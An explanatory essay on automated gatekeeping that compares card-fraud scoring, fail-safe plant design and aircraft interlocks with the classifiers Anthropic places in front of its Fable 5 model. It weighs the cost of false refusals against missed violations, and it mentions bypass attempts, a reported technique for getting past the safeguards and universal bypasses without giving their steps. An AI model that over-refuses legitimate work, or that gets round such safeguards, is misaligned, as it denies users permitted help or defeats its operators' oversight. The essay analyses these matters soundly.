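# Limits of automated gatekeeping: false refusals, outages and single points of control

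## What an automated gate is and how it can fail

An automated gate is a system that checks an operation before or while it happens and can refuse it without a human decision. Banks use such gates for payments, railways use them for trains, and AI companies use them for their models. The gates are meant to prevent harm, such as a theft or a collision. But a gate sometimes stops harmless operations, it sometimes breaks, and somebody always controls it.

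A customer in a shop puts a card in the terminal and sees the word "declined". The PSR's *What happens when a consumer uses a debit or credit card?*, a diagram from the UK's payments regulator, shows the route a payment request takes. The shop sends the request to its acquirer, the bank that handles the shop's card takings. The acquirer passes it through the card scheme, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks the account and then approves, declines or asks for more proof of identity. If the issuer approves, the acquirer tells the shop to go ahead.

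The scheme usually adds a fraud estimate along this route. Visa's software scores a payment from 1 to 99 in about a millisecond, using more than 500 features such as the amount, the time of day and whether the card has been used in that shop before, according to PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* (2019). Mastercard's equivalent score runs from 001 to 998 and can reach the bank inside the authorisation message, according to its *Decision Intelligence* (2024). In both schemes, the issuer still decides whether to approve the payment.

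*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a statistical model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud, and a set of rules uses that score to accept the payment, decline it, or send it to a human analyst. If a rule accepts every payment that scores below 0.5, then 0.5 is the threshold, the estimated probability of a violation above which the gate refuses. Several rules can apply to the same payment and call for different actions, so each rule has a priority, and the gate follows the one with the highest.

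### Estimates and fixed rules

The customer in the shop may have been nowhere near the fraud threshold. Only a small portion of declines come from suspected fraud, according to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, a paper on the company's system for outages. Most come from spending limits or from too little money in the account. Those checks involve no guesswork because they only compare the purchase with the limit or the balance.

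A single gate can contain two kinds of check. One is a fixed rule, which tests a condition that is clearly true or false. For example, a permission list lets only the people it names open a file, and an interlock stops a microwave oven from running while its door is open. PaymentsJournal recounts that before Visa introduced neural networks in 1993, cashiers searched a printed book of stolen card numbers. That was also a fixed rule, applied by a person. A fixed rule can work exactly as written and still give the wrong answer, as when a card was stolen after the book was printed and so was not listed.

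An estimating check infers something that nobody can observe directly at the time, such as whether the person holding a card is its owner. Gates in front of AI models are mostly estimating checks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on every request to its Fable models to catch requests for malware and attack tools, among other things. The words of a question are only a limited guide to what the person asking means to do with the answer. Most blocked requests go to a fallback, a less capable model that answers instead, but attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

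The two kinds mix in practice. In the systems that Aparício and colleagues describe, a rule triggered by a suspicious payment can blacklist the customer's email address, after which another rule declines every payment from that address. The estimate has then become a fixed rule, which may outlast the suspicion behind it. Rules also become less effective as fraudsters change their methods. When the researchers tested their optimiser on the rules of two real clients, it maintained performance using about half of the rules in one case and about a fifth in the other.

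### Three ways to fail

The most familiar failure is a wrong decision. A false refusal, which statisticians call a false positive, blocks a legitimate operation. A missed violation, or false negative, lets through an operation that the gate was meant to stop. Engineers who protect chemical plants call the first error a spurious trip, meaning a protective shutdown without a real hazard, as when a relay pops open and the plant stops. Industry standards class this as a "safe failure". According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an extract from a textbook on plant protection, many engineers dislike that term because nuisance trips are not safe and the lost production is expensive.

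A gate can also be unavailable. It then makes no decisions, and what happens to the waiting operations depends on arrangements made beforehand. During a World Cup match, a fault at a payment processor stopped small businesses from taking payments, as Adams (2026) reported in *Worldpay's World Cup outage puts payments resiliency in the spotlight*. If the issuing bank is unavailable, Visa "stands in" and decides by rules that the bank has set in advance. Banks write these rules cautiously. Visa gives an approval rate of 67% under stand-in rules, against 93% when banks decide for themselves. Unless outages coincide with waves of fraud, most of that gap must be payments the bank would have approved. Visa (2020) announced a replacement for these rules, a model that imitates each bank's past behaviour and made the same decision as the bank 95% of the time in Visa's own simulation.

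The third failure needs no malfunction, because whoever controls a gate can use it for their own ends or switch it off. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, came under US sanctions in August 2025 for authorising arrest warrants against Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister. Corlin (2026) reported in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* that Guillou can't use most credit cards in Europe, where he lives, because Visa and Mastercard dominate the market and American companies may not serve him. Some banks go further than the law requires and automatically reject payments from anyone under sanctions. A supporter of the sanctions would say that the gate worked. About half of cardholders who meet a false decline pay with another card, according to a study that PaymentsJournal quotes, but another card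 from the same two networks wouldn't help Guillou.

His case illustrates a single point of control, which is one party or component whose decision alone can stop an operation for everyone who depends on it. Control can also be used to allow operations. Operators can turn fraud rules off at any time, and many gates have an override, which lets an authorised person proceed despite a refusal. A signaller, for example, can tell a driver to pass a signal that is stuck at red. Overrides let people get past false refusals, but they also let violations through if the wrong person has the authority to use them.

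### Why one error trades against the other

Suppose 10,000 card payments pass through a bank's gate in a morning and 100 of them are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all operations that really are violations, is then 1%. These numbers are invented. The base rate is higher than in real life (PaymentsJournal put fraud on Visa's network below 0.1%) so that no cell of the table is nearly empty. The bank sets its threshold at 0.5.

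| | Payment was fraudulent | Payment was legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate refused it | 50 (correct refusals) | 20 (false refusals) |
| Gate allowed it | 50 (missed violations) | 9,880 (correctly allowed) |

Half of the fraud gets through. The bank doesn't like this and lowers the threshold to 0.1. The gate now also refuses the 210 payments with scores between 0.1 and 0.5, of which 30 were fraudulent and 180 were not. Missed violations fall from 50 to 20, and false refusals rise from 20 to 200. (Most refusals now hit honest customers, which is what a low base rate tends to do.)

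Different numbers would change the size of this trade-off but not its direction. Lowering the threshold does not change any scores and only adds refusals. Each added refusal stops either a fraud, which reduces missed violations by one, or a legitimate payment, which increases false refusals by one. With the same detector, a lower threshold can therefore never increase missed violations or reduce false refusals. Raising it has the opposite effect. The bank could miss no fraud by refusing everything, which would turn away 9,900 legitimate payments, or it could allow everything and miss all 100 frauds. The best threshold between these extremes depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

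Reducing one kind of error without increasing the other requires a better detector. Suppose the bank starts checking whether the customer's phone is near the card, and this moves the scores of fraudulent and legitimate payments further apart. With the threshold back at 0.5, the gate might now refuse 80 of the 100 frauds and still only 20 legitimate payments. It would then match the old detector's false refusals at 0.5 and its missed frauds at 0.1.

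A fall in one type of error, reported alone, is therefore weak evidence that a gate has improved. In a survey of 300 payments executives for Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* (2026), 83% said that AI had significantly reduced false positives and the loss of customers. That may well be true, but a bank can reduce false positives whenever it likes by raising its threshold, and Mastercard sells the detectors. Figures for both savings and false positives are more useful. Aparício and colleagues cite such a pair from earlier work by Duman and colleagues, who tuned the weights of a set of fraud rules. Their optimiser found a setting that raised savings by 212% and false positives by 67%. After adjusting it by hand, they settled for increases of 189% and 35%, giving up some savings to turn away fewer honest customers.

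Operators sometimes state their choice openly. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the model's safeguards at launch as "deliberately conservative" and warns that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Anthropic also promised to reduce false positives after launch. Its later account, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the repeated tuning this takes, since a classifier has to learn where a topic's boundary lies, avoid errors on both sides of it, and withstand attempts to evade the classifier.

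### When the gate itself breaks

When a gate breaks, it can fail closed and block everything, or fail open and let everything through. In a power cut, an electric lock that needs power to open keeps the door shut, while one that needs power to stay locked releases it. Security specialists tend to regard failing open as a defect, and MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes it. In a fire, however, a door that fails open lets people leave the building.

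Two further terms describe the whole system that a gate protects. A fail-safe system is designed so that a fault puts it in a safe state, where it can stay without causing harm. The standard example is railway signalling, where a fault turns the signals red and the trains stop. A fail-operational system is designed to keep performing its function after a fault. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (Koopman, 2014) gives the example of an airliner with two engines, which can fly and land on one. An aircraft in mid-air can't stop safely as a train can, so it has to carry spares, and these help only if they fail separately. If both engines draw on one fuel pump, a fault in the pump can stop both at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts or checks fail together.

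Engineers use these terms inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that the main car-safety standards leave fail-safe and fail-operational undefined and that published definitions contradict one another. They reserve fail-operational for systems that lose no required performance, and call a system fail-degraded if it continues safely with reduced performance, like a car engine in limp-home mode. By that stricter test, an airliner on one engine may be only fail-degraded. The label also depends on whether it is applied to a component or the whole system, as their example of electronic steering shows. Two motors turn the wheels, and if one develops a fault, it fails safe by no longer applying force. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the force required, and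 fail-degraded if it supplies less but enough to drive safely.

For this reason, "fail-safe" means little until someone has specified the safe state, what it applies to and which fault it guards against. Stolte and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which holds that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure, and the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who pointed out that a safe state belongs to the thing under control, not to the computer controlling it. Whether stopping is safe also depends on how soon help is needed. In an example from a forum post, Instrumentation Tools' *Safety-critical systems*, an infusion pump can stop and sound an alarm because the patient can wait for a nurse. A ventilator can't do this because its patient can't wait.

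The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes between *fail safe* and *fail secure*. A system that fails safe protects life and property but may let an intruder in, as when a door unlocks. A system that fails secure keeps the intruder out but may cause damage, as when a door stays locked. In everyday speech either door might be called "fail-safe", so the label doesn't tell us which one a building needs.

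The same goes for the card payment. A refusal is safe for the bank, whose money stays where it was, but whether it is safe for the customer depends on whether she was buying a magazine or insulin. Sweden makes roughly this distinction by letting the gate fail open for essentials. Since July 2026, under an agreement described in the Riksbank's *Offline payments*, shops that lose their data connection can still take cards for goods such as food, medicine and fuel for up to seven days. The customer enters a PIN, and the chip on the card approves the purchase by itself, up to a set amount.

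### Where opinions divide

People hold roughly four views on how to build and run such gates. One is that a gate should refuse uncertain cases, because a missed violation may do irreversible damage, while a refused customer can usually try again. Another is that operations should keep running, because much of what a gate stops may be legitimate and stopping can itself hurt people. Some would rather have the gate refuse in degrees, with fallbacks, exceptions and appeals, so that mistakes do less harm and people can correct them. Others worry mainly about who controls the gate, and want no single party to be able to stop an operation for everyone.

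Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. How often are refusals wrong once a gate is in real use? Does adding more checks reduce both missed violations and false refusals, or does it reduce missed violations but increase false refusals? When a gate breaks, does blocking everything do more harm than letting everything through?

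## The case for refusing when in doubt

People who want a gate to refuse when in doubt can accept that most doubtful operations are legitimate. They argue that a missed violation can do far more damage than a false refusal and is harder to notice, so an operator should not give the two errors equal weight when setting the gate. Designers of computer systems and chemical plants have followed this reasoning for decades, and a short calculation shows when it is correct.

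### Permission as the default

The classic statement of the view in computer security comes from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, who set out eight principles for software that controls access to stored information. They called one of them "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. A system that follows it refuses every request unless somebody has given explicit permission. The alternative is to allow every request unless somebody has listed a reason to refuse it, as with the cashiers' printed book of stolen card numbers. (NIST's glossary would call this fail secure.)

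Saltzer and Schroeder prefer systems that work by permission to those that work by exclusion, mainly because mistakes in a permission system tend to produce refusals, which people notice quickly. Mistakes in an exclusion system tend to produce access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose an administrator is setting up access to a hospital's files. If she has to list everyone who is allowed in, she might leave out a doctor who needs the files, but the doctor will call her and she can correct the list the same day. If she has to list everyone who is barred, she might leave out a former employee, who could then open the files without anyone noticing.

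They also reasoned that nobody thinks carefully about every file in a large system, so the default decides what happens to the neglected ones. An exclusion list is also harder to write than a permission list, because its author has to anticipate every way someone might misuse the system rather than just know who needs to get in.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit as an everyday example of fail-safe defaults. Outsiders can never enter through it, and insiders may leave through it only in an emergency.

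Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that refusing access can do harm. Their list of security violations includes stopping an authorised user from reaching information, whether by crashing the system or by "firing a bullet into a computer". They also described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful review but may still be fine.

Their argument is about fixed rules, and it applies only partly to gates that estimate. An estimating gate makes mistakes every day even when nobody has slipped up, and a complaint about one mistake doesn't tell the operator how to avoid the next. Mistaken refusals are still generally easier to notice than missed violations, because a person usually knows when their request fails, while a missed violation may stay hidden until the damage appears. But the operator benefits only if the person also recognises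 the refusal as a mistake and reports it.

### Stopping when the power fails

Plant engineers apply the same preference to hardware. On a pipe that feeds a pressurised tank, for example, compressed air normally holds a shutdown valve open against a spring. A sensor measures the pressure in the tank. If the pressure goes over a limit, a controller switches off its output signal, a small electrical valve releases the air, and the spring pushes the shutdown valve closed.

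Engineers call this design de-energise-to-trip, because the valve needs energy to stay open and closes without it. A power cut, a severed cable or a burst air line therefore has the same effect as a command to shut down. Lift brakes work the same way, with current holding the brake off and springs applying it when the current stops. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, describes de-energise-to-trip as the most common and preferred approach in plant protection. The same principle can cover faults in the controller itself. Rockwell Automation's manual page *De-Energize to Trip systems* describes a controller that sets all its outputs to zero when it detects a fault.

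Sensors also need to fail safely. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, describes a system in which high temperature is dangerous. If a stronger signal stands for a higher temperature, the controller will treat a lost signal as a low temperature and add heat, and the high-temperature alarm will not sound. Engineers can prevent this by reversing the sensor so that a weaker signal stands for a higher temperature. The controller then responds to a lost signal as it would to overheating, by cooling the system.

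Opening a valve is sometimes safer than closing it. In this system, a valve that supplies steam should close when its air supply fails, but one that supplies refrigerant should open. According to the guide, engineers should use a hazard analysis of the particular process to determine the safe position.

This approach causes more spurious trips, since a loose wire now stops a plant in which nothing is wrong. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, accepts this as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production. But according to Kenexis, a design that needs power to trip can be suitable where spurious trips do harm. Lundteigen gives the example of a car's airbag, which can make the driver lose control if it goes off without a crash. The engineering tradition therefore supports refusing when in doubt much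 more strongly where a needless stop is expensive but safe than where it can injure someone.

### The cost rule

The calculation needs two costs. Let M be the cost of a missed violation and R the cost of a false refusal, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose that an operation has probability *p* of being a violation. If the gate allows it, the expected cost is *p*M. If the gate refuses it, the operation was legitimate with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)R. Refusing is cheaper when

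*p*M > (1 − *p*)R.

Adding *p*R to both sides gives *p*(R + M) > R, and dividing by R + M gives

*p* > R / (R + M).

The right-hand side is the best threshold. It depends only on how many times worse a missed violation is than a false refusal.

| Cost of a missed violation | Best threshold | Wrong refusals per 1,000, for operations exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| M = R | 50% | 500 |
| M = 9R | 10% | 900 |
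| M = 99R | 1% | 990 |
| M = 999R | 0.1% | 999 |

In the last row, M is 999R. If 1,000 requests each have a 0.1% chance of being a violation, then on average one is a violation and 999 are legitimate. Allowing them all and refusing them all both lead to a loss of 999R, so the operator has no reason to prefer either. If each request has a 0.2% chance instead, then on average two are violations and 998 are legitimate. Allowing them all leads to a loss of 1,998R and refusing them all to a loss of 998R, so the operator should refuse, even though on average 998 of the 1,000 refusals will be wrong.

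The strongest point in favour of strict gates is that if a missed violation really is 999 times as harmful as a false refusal, a well-set gate's refusals just above the threshold will nearly all hit innocent users. That pattern is therefore not evidence that a gate is badly set, though people who learn of it tend to conclude so. Refusals far above the threshold can still be mostly right, so the gate as a whole need not be wrong 99.9% of the time.

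An operator can also use the rule to test a decision it has already made. The bank in the invented example lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, which stopped 30 more frauds and turned away 180 more honest customers. That was worth doing only if a missed fraud costs the bank more than six times as much as a false refusal.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with classifiers in front of it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It blocked a much wider range with Fable because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models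 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without being trained for the task. That ability is useful for gene therapy but might also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

At launch, the classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic later explained that it did this on purpose, knowing it would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". It also wanted to release Fable quickly. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody, including the many people with no interest in biology. Without a strict gate, biologists probably wouldn't have had access to Fable in June either.

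Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the equivalent gate for cybersecurity. Besides harmful requests, the classifier is set to block some that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's default, with strong evidence of safety taking the place of a name on a list.

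The margin also helps against people who try to get past the classifiers. Anthropic expects most successful attempts to be narrow, and someone who gets slightly past the boundary will mostly get answers to requests that were harmless anyway. The company aims to make serious attempts slow and expensive enough for it to detect them, and doesn't expect to make the gate impossible to bypass. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Saltzer and Schroeder called the same idea "work factor", the cost of getting round a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. They doubted that anyone could calculate it reliably for most computer systems.

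Fable 5 went offline on 12 June because of a US government order and returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic trained the classifier to stop one reported technique for getting past the safeguards, and it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure what share of all misuse gets through.

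The July change looks hard to justify under the cost rule. Anthropic had tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do the same work the technique had unlocked in Fable, which it described as routine and defensive. If so, M was close to zero for these requests, and programmers faced extra refusals for very little protection. Anthropic developed the classifier with the government while the order was in force, so the change may have been made more to get the model back to its users than because those particular requests were dangerous.

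The revision of 7 August went in the other direction. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should stop, describing harmless uses in detail, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company expected the biggest improvement in clinical work and in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

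The launch gate wasn't necessarily too strict, even if it was wrong about 85% of the time. That figure may be roughly right, since Anthropic is now content for Fable to answer most of what it used to divert. But a crude classifier might only be able to place a question about symptoms in a group where 0.5% of requests are dangerous, while a better one might place it in a group where the figure is 0.01%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the operator should refuse the question in June and allow it in August, even if its view of the harm from a wrong refusal or a dangerous answer hasn't changed.

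The announcement gives no rate of missed violations, so it is hard to tell whether this is what happened. A higher threshold alone could have produced the same fall, although Anthropic reports that the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless questions from risky ones. Anthropic also says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad purposes).

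Anthropic has kept its safeguards strict for specialists. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the new version of Fable. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers still divert a large share of dual-use questions.

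### When M is a guess

M is the weakest input to the cost rule. Anthropic calls misuse potentially catastrophic but puts no number on it. It reports that Fable could give a malicious actor significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, who judge that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is good reason to think that dangerous users exist, but it doesn't establish how many of them would use Fable, how much closer to a weapon it would bring them, or how many people they would hurt.

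The threshold depends heavily on the guess for M. If M is 999 times R, the threshold should be 0.1%, but it rises to about 1% if M is ten times smaller and falls to about 0.01% if M is ten times larger. An operator who is free to imagine any M can justify refusing anything, because a big enough disaster outweighs every inconvenience even if its chance is one in a billion.

R is uncertain too, and most of it falls on the users and not on the operator who chooses the threshold. In Anthropic's case, some users even pay for the refusal. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An operator in this position has some reason to underestimate R. (Most of M would fall on other people as well, so it could underestimate both.)

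Defenders of strict gates can reply that any threshold for refusing implies a guess about how the two harms compare. If a gate refuses whenever the probability of misuse exceeds *t*, it treats the harm from misuse, M, as (1 − *t*)/*t* times the harm from a false refusal, R. Someone who would refuse a virology question only when misuse is more likely than not is therefore treating help with a biological weapon as no worse than annoying one student. Few people believe that, and it seems better to state a rough figure that others can criticise than to leave an absurd one implicit.

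Safety engineers can rely less on the exact figure by first setting an upper limit on risk and forbidding any activity above it. This is part of the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle from the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Below the limit, they weigh costs against benefits and spend more on reducing a large risk than a small one. Lundteigen notes that this is sometimes controversial because it requires putting a value on a human life. The upper limit removes the worst cases from that calculation, but someone still has to estimate the risk to know whether it exceeds the limit.

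A better reply is that an operator that starts strict hears complaints and can relax, as Anthropic did in August, while one that starts lenient may learn that it was wrong from a disaster. This seems right, but complaints only provide information about R. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the gate prevented one or that nobody tried to cause one. Strict operation can therefore lead to a better detector while leaving M almost as uncertain as it was on the first day.

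### When the refused work is protective

Some false refusals block people trying to prevent the same harm that the gate exists to prevent, but the rule counts every false refusal as an equal nuisance. After Fable 5's launch, SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads an offensive security research team at IBM, as saying that the model rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards.

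Those are anecdotes from the first days, but Anthropic's own description of the gate also shows that defenders lose something. The company blocks penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weak points. It recognises this as routine professional work, but whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, and Anthropic says it needs better controls before it can limit access to the right people. It considers some other tasks low-risk, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but still blocks "a large fraction" of these as part of the margin. It doesn't intend to block debugging, installing security patches or investigating an attack, but accepts that the margin will sometimes block them.

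Some questions about medicine could also look alarming out of context. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Protective work limits how low the threshold should go. Suppose one false refusal in a hundred leaves a software flaw unfixed, and an attacker uses the flaw to do as much damage as a missed violation would. R is then at least M/100, and the threshold should be no lower than about 1%, however large M is, because R grows along with it. The figure of one in a hundred is invented, and the true figure could be far smaller. In biology it probably is, since a delayed vaccine project rarely leads to as many deaths as an engineered pandemic could.

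Defenders of the margin answer that the people doing the most important protective work can get access in other ways. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders on the day it launched Fable 5, and by November organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The cost rule supports this approach because a hospital security team that has proved its identity is much less likely to be planning an attack than an anonymous user who types the same words. The team's request can therefore pass the threshold even if the anonymous user's is refused. Verified access helps less when the defender is a lone programmer with no organisation to vouch for them.

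Most refused users also get an answer from the fallback model, which reduces R and so justifies a somewhat stricter gate. For a student, the weaker answer may serve just as well. Specialists lose more. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the fallback model at launch lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

### When refused users go elsewhere

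The rule also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If a violator can get the same help from another system, a refusal only sends them there. Suppose nine out of ten violators would succeed elsewhere. Refusing them all then prevents only a tenth of the harm, so M/10 replaces M in the rule. With M = 999R, the threshold should rise from 0.1% to about 1%.

Legitimate users can leave too, which weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's original argument that a mistaken refusal would come to light because the person affected would complain. A programmer who can switch to a competitor's model in a minute may not bother to complain. The operator then sees fewer complaints and may conclude that the gate has improved. Saltzer and Schroeder had a separate principle for this sort of problem, "psychological acceptability", which holds that protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely.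 Anthropic didn't report in its announcements about Fable 5 how many refused users went elsewhere, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Anthropic replies that it is most concerned about help people can't get elsewhere. In cybersecurity, it aims to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix the rest. Such a refusal is useful even if an attacker goes elsewhere, because the attacker ends up with a weaker tool. The reply is less convincing for the margin, which includes tasks that other models can do. Refusing those tasks prevents little harm directly. It is justified only because the classifier can't reliably separate them from dangerous ones, and this reason becomes weaker as the classifier improves.

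The case for refusing when in doubt also gets weaker as other models improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same bypass would score zero today, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. An operator who wants to refuse when in doubt therefore has to keep lowering M as other models improve, and to allow requests that it was right to refuse a year earlier.

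## The case for keeping operations running

In the cost rule, R is the harm done by each false refusal and M is the harm done by a missed violation. The argument for strict gates depends on R being small compared with M. People who want operations to keep running dispute this, arguing that a refusal is an action like any other and can injure the person refused or bystanders. If R is as large as M, a gate that refuses on a 1% suspicion does about 99 times as much harm as it prevents.

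The case for keeping operations running is most persuasive for systems that can't safely be turned off. An aircraft on a wet runway must be able to brake without waiting for permission, and a car that stops in the middle of a junction is a hazard.

### When a "safe failure" does harm

Plant engineers' terminology makes the harms of unnecessary shutdowns easy to overlook. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, "safe failures" include spurious trips and faults that make a spurious trip more likely. "Safe" here refers only to the hazard the system guards against, not to other harm the shutdown may cause.

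Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, list several harms of unneeded shutdowns besides lost production. Shutting down and restarting puts extra stress on equipment. Restarting is also dangerous because temperatures, pressures and flows are all changing at once. False alarms make people lose confidence in the protection. In one of their examples, a detector mistakes a reflection of the sun for a fire. Operators who have seen that happen a few times may react slowly to the next alarm, even if it is real, so false refusals can later lead to missed violations.

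A safety system can create a hazard by tripping. An airbag that fires on an open road is one example. Lundteigen and Rausand give another: a valve on the outlet of a production separator, the vessel that splits the flow from an oil well into oil, gas and water. Closing the valve protects what is downstream, but if the well keeps flowing, the separator fills up.

Other sources treat false trips differently. IEC 61511, which covers the process industries, requires designers to estimate how often a safety function will trip without cause, but doesn't specify what to do with the estimate. OREDA, a source of reliability data for the offshore industry, classes a spurious activation as a critical failure because it interrupts production. Rausand writes in *System Reliability Theory* that a safety system has two main functions, to act when a hazard appears and not to act when there is none.

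The "safe" label also affects design through a measure called the safe failure fraction. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Architectural Constraints*, define it as

SFF = (S + DD) / (S + DD + DU),

where S is the rate of safe failures, DD the rate of dangerous failures that the system detects, and DU the rate of dangerous failures that it doesn't. Suppose a component has 5 safe failures, 3 detected dangerous ones and 2 undetected dangerous ones per million hours. Its score is 8/10, or 80%. A jumpier component with 15 safe failures and the same dangerous ones scores 18/20, or 90%. It is no less likely to fail when someone needs it, and it stops the plant three times as often, but it gets the better score.

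Engineers who follow IEC 61508 use the safe failure fraction to decide how much redundancy a design needs. Spurious trips count as safe failures, so more of them could in principle justify less redundancy. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, questioned whether such rules have their intended effect.

Lost production is the objection that deserves the most suspicion. A plant's owner pays for a needless shutdown, while workers and neighbours would suffer most from an explosion, so the owner has a motive to exaggerate R. The dangers of restarting and the loss of confidence don't create this conflict of interest, because they fall on the people the protection is for.

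### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 64 passengers and six crew landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. An A320 slows with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from its engines, and ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift. Spoilers and reverse thrust help on a runway but could cause a crash if used in flight, so Airbus had built in an automatic check that had to be passed before either could be used.

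The gate followed fixed rules. The spoilers would rise only if each of the two main landing gears carried at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to be compressed, regardless of wheel speed. The brakes depended on a separate wheel-speed condition. The official accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives these conditions and a second-by-second record of the landing.

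Pilots on earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. But the wind had shifted behind them, and they touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The aircraft was tilted slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left gear did not register contact.

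The pilots thought both sides of the landing gear were down. They tried the brakes, which did nothing, and four seconds after the first contact they had set the reverse levers to full. The gate blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust until the left gear registered contact, nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers were fully up two seconds after that, the brakes began to work after about four seconds, and reverse thrust reached full power after five. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (about 133 km/h), hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

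A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft slowed by an average of about 2.1 metres per second every second. At that rate, it needed about 1,820 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 metres of runway left. When the left gear registered, it needed about 1,490 metres and had 1,275. The real margin at first contact would have been smaller, since the devices take a few seconds to deploy and brakes grip poorly while the wings carry the weight.

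The investigators nevertheless blamed the Warsaw accident, which killed two people, mainly on the crew, who could have abandoned the landing and tried again. They said the design "also affected" the crew's actions, as did a manual that gave too little information on how extra speed lengthens a landing. They also found that the crew could not override the gate in an emergency.

But the case does show how a sound rule can fail. The designers needed to know whether the aircraft was on the ground, and they used weight and wheel speed as signs of that. These signs are usually reliable, but they failed when the aircraft landed fast with one side touching down first. Blocking the spoilers was vital and did no harm a second before touchdown, but a second after it, each further second of blocking used up more than 80 metres of runway. Only a better way of detecting the ground could have reduced the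 risk of blocking the spoilers after landing without increasing the risk of deploying them in the air.

### Waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car would sometimes ask a human to confirm its choice before it moved. According to Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

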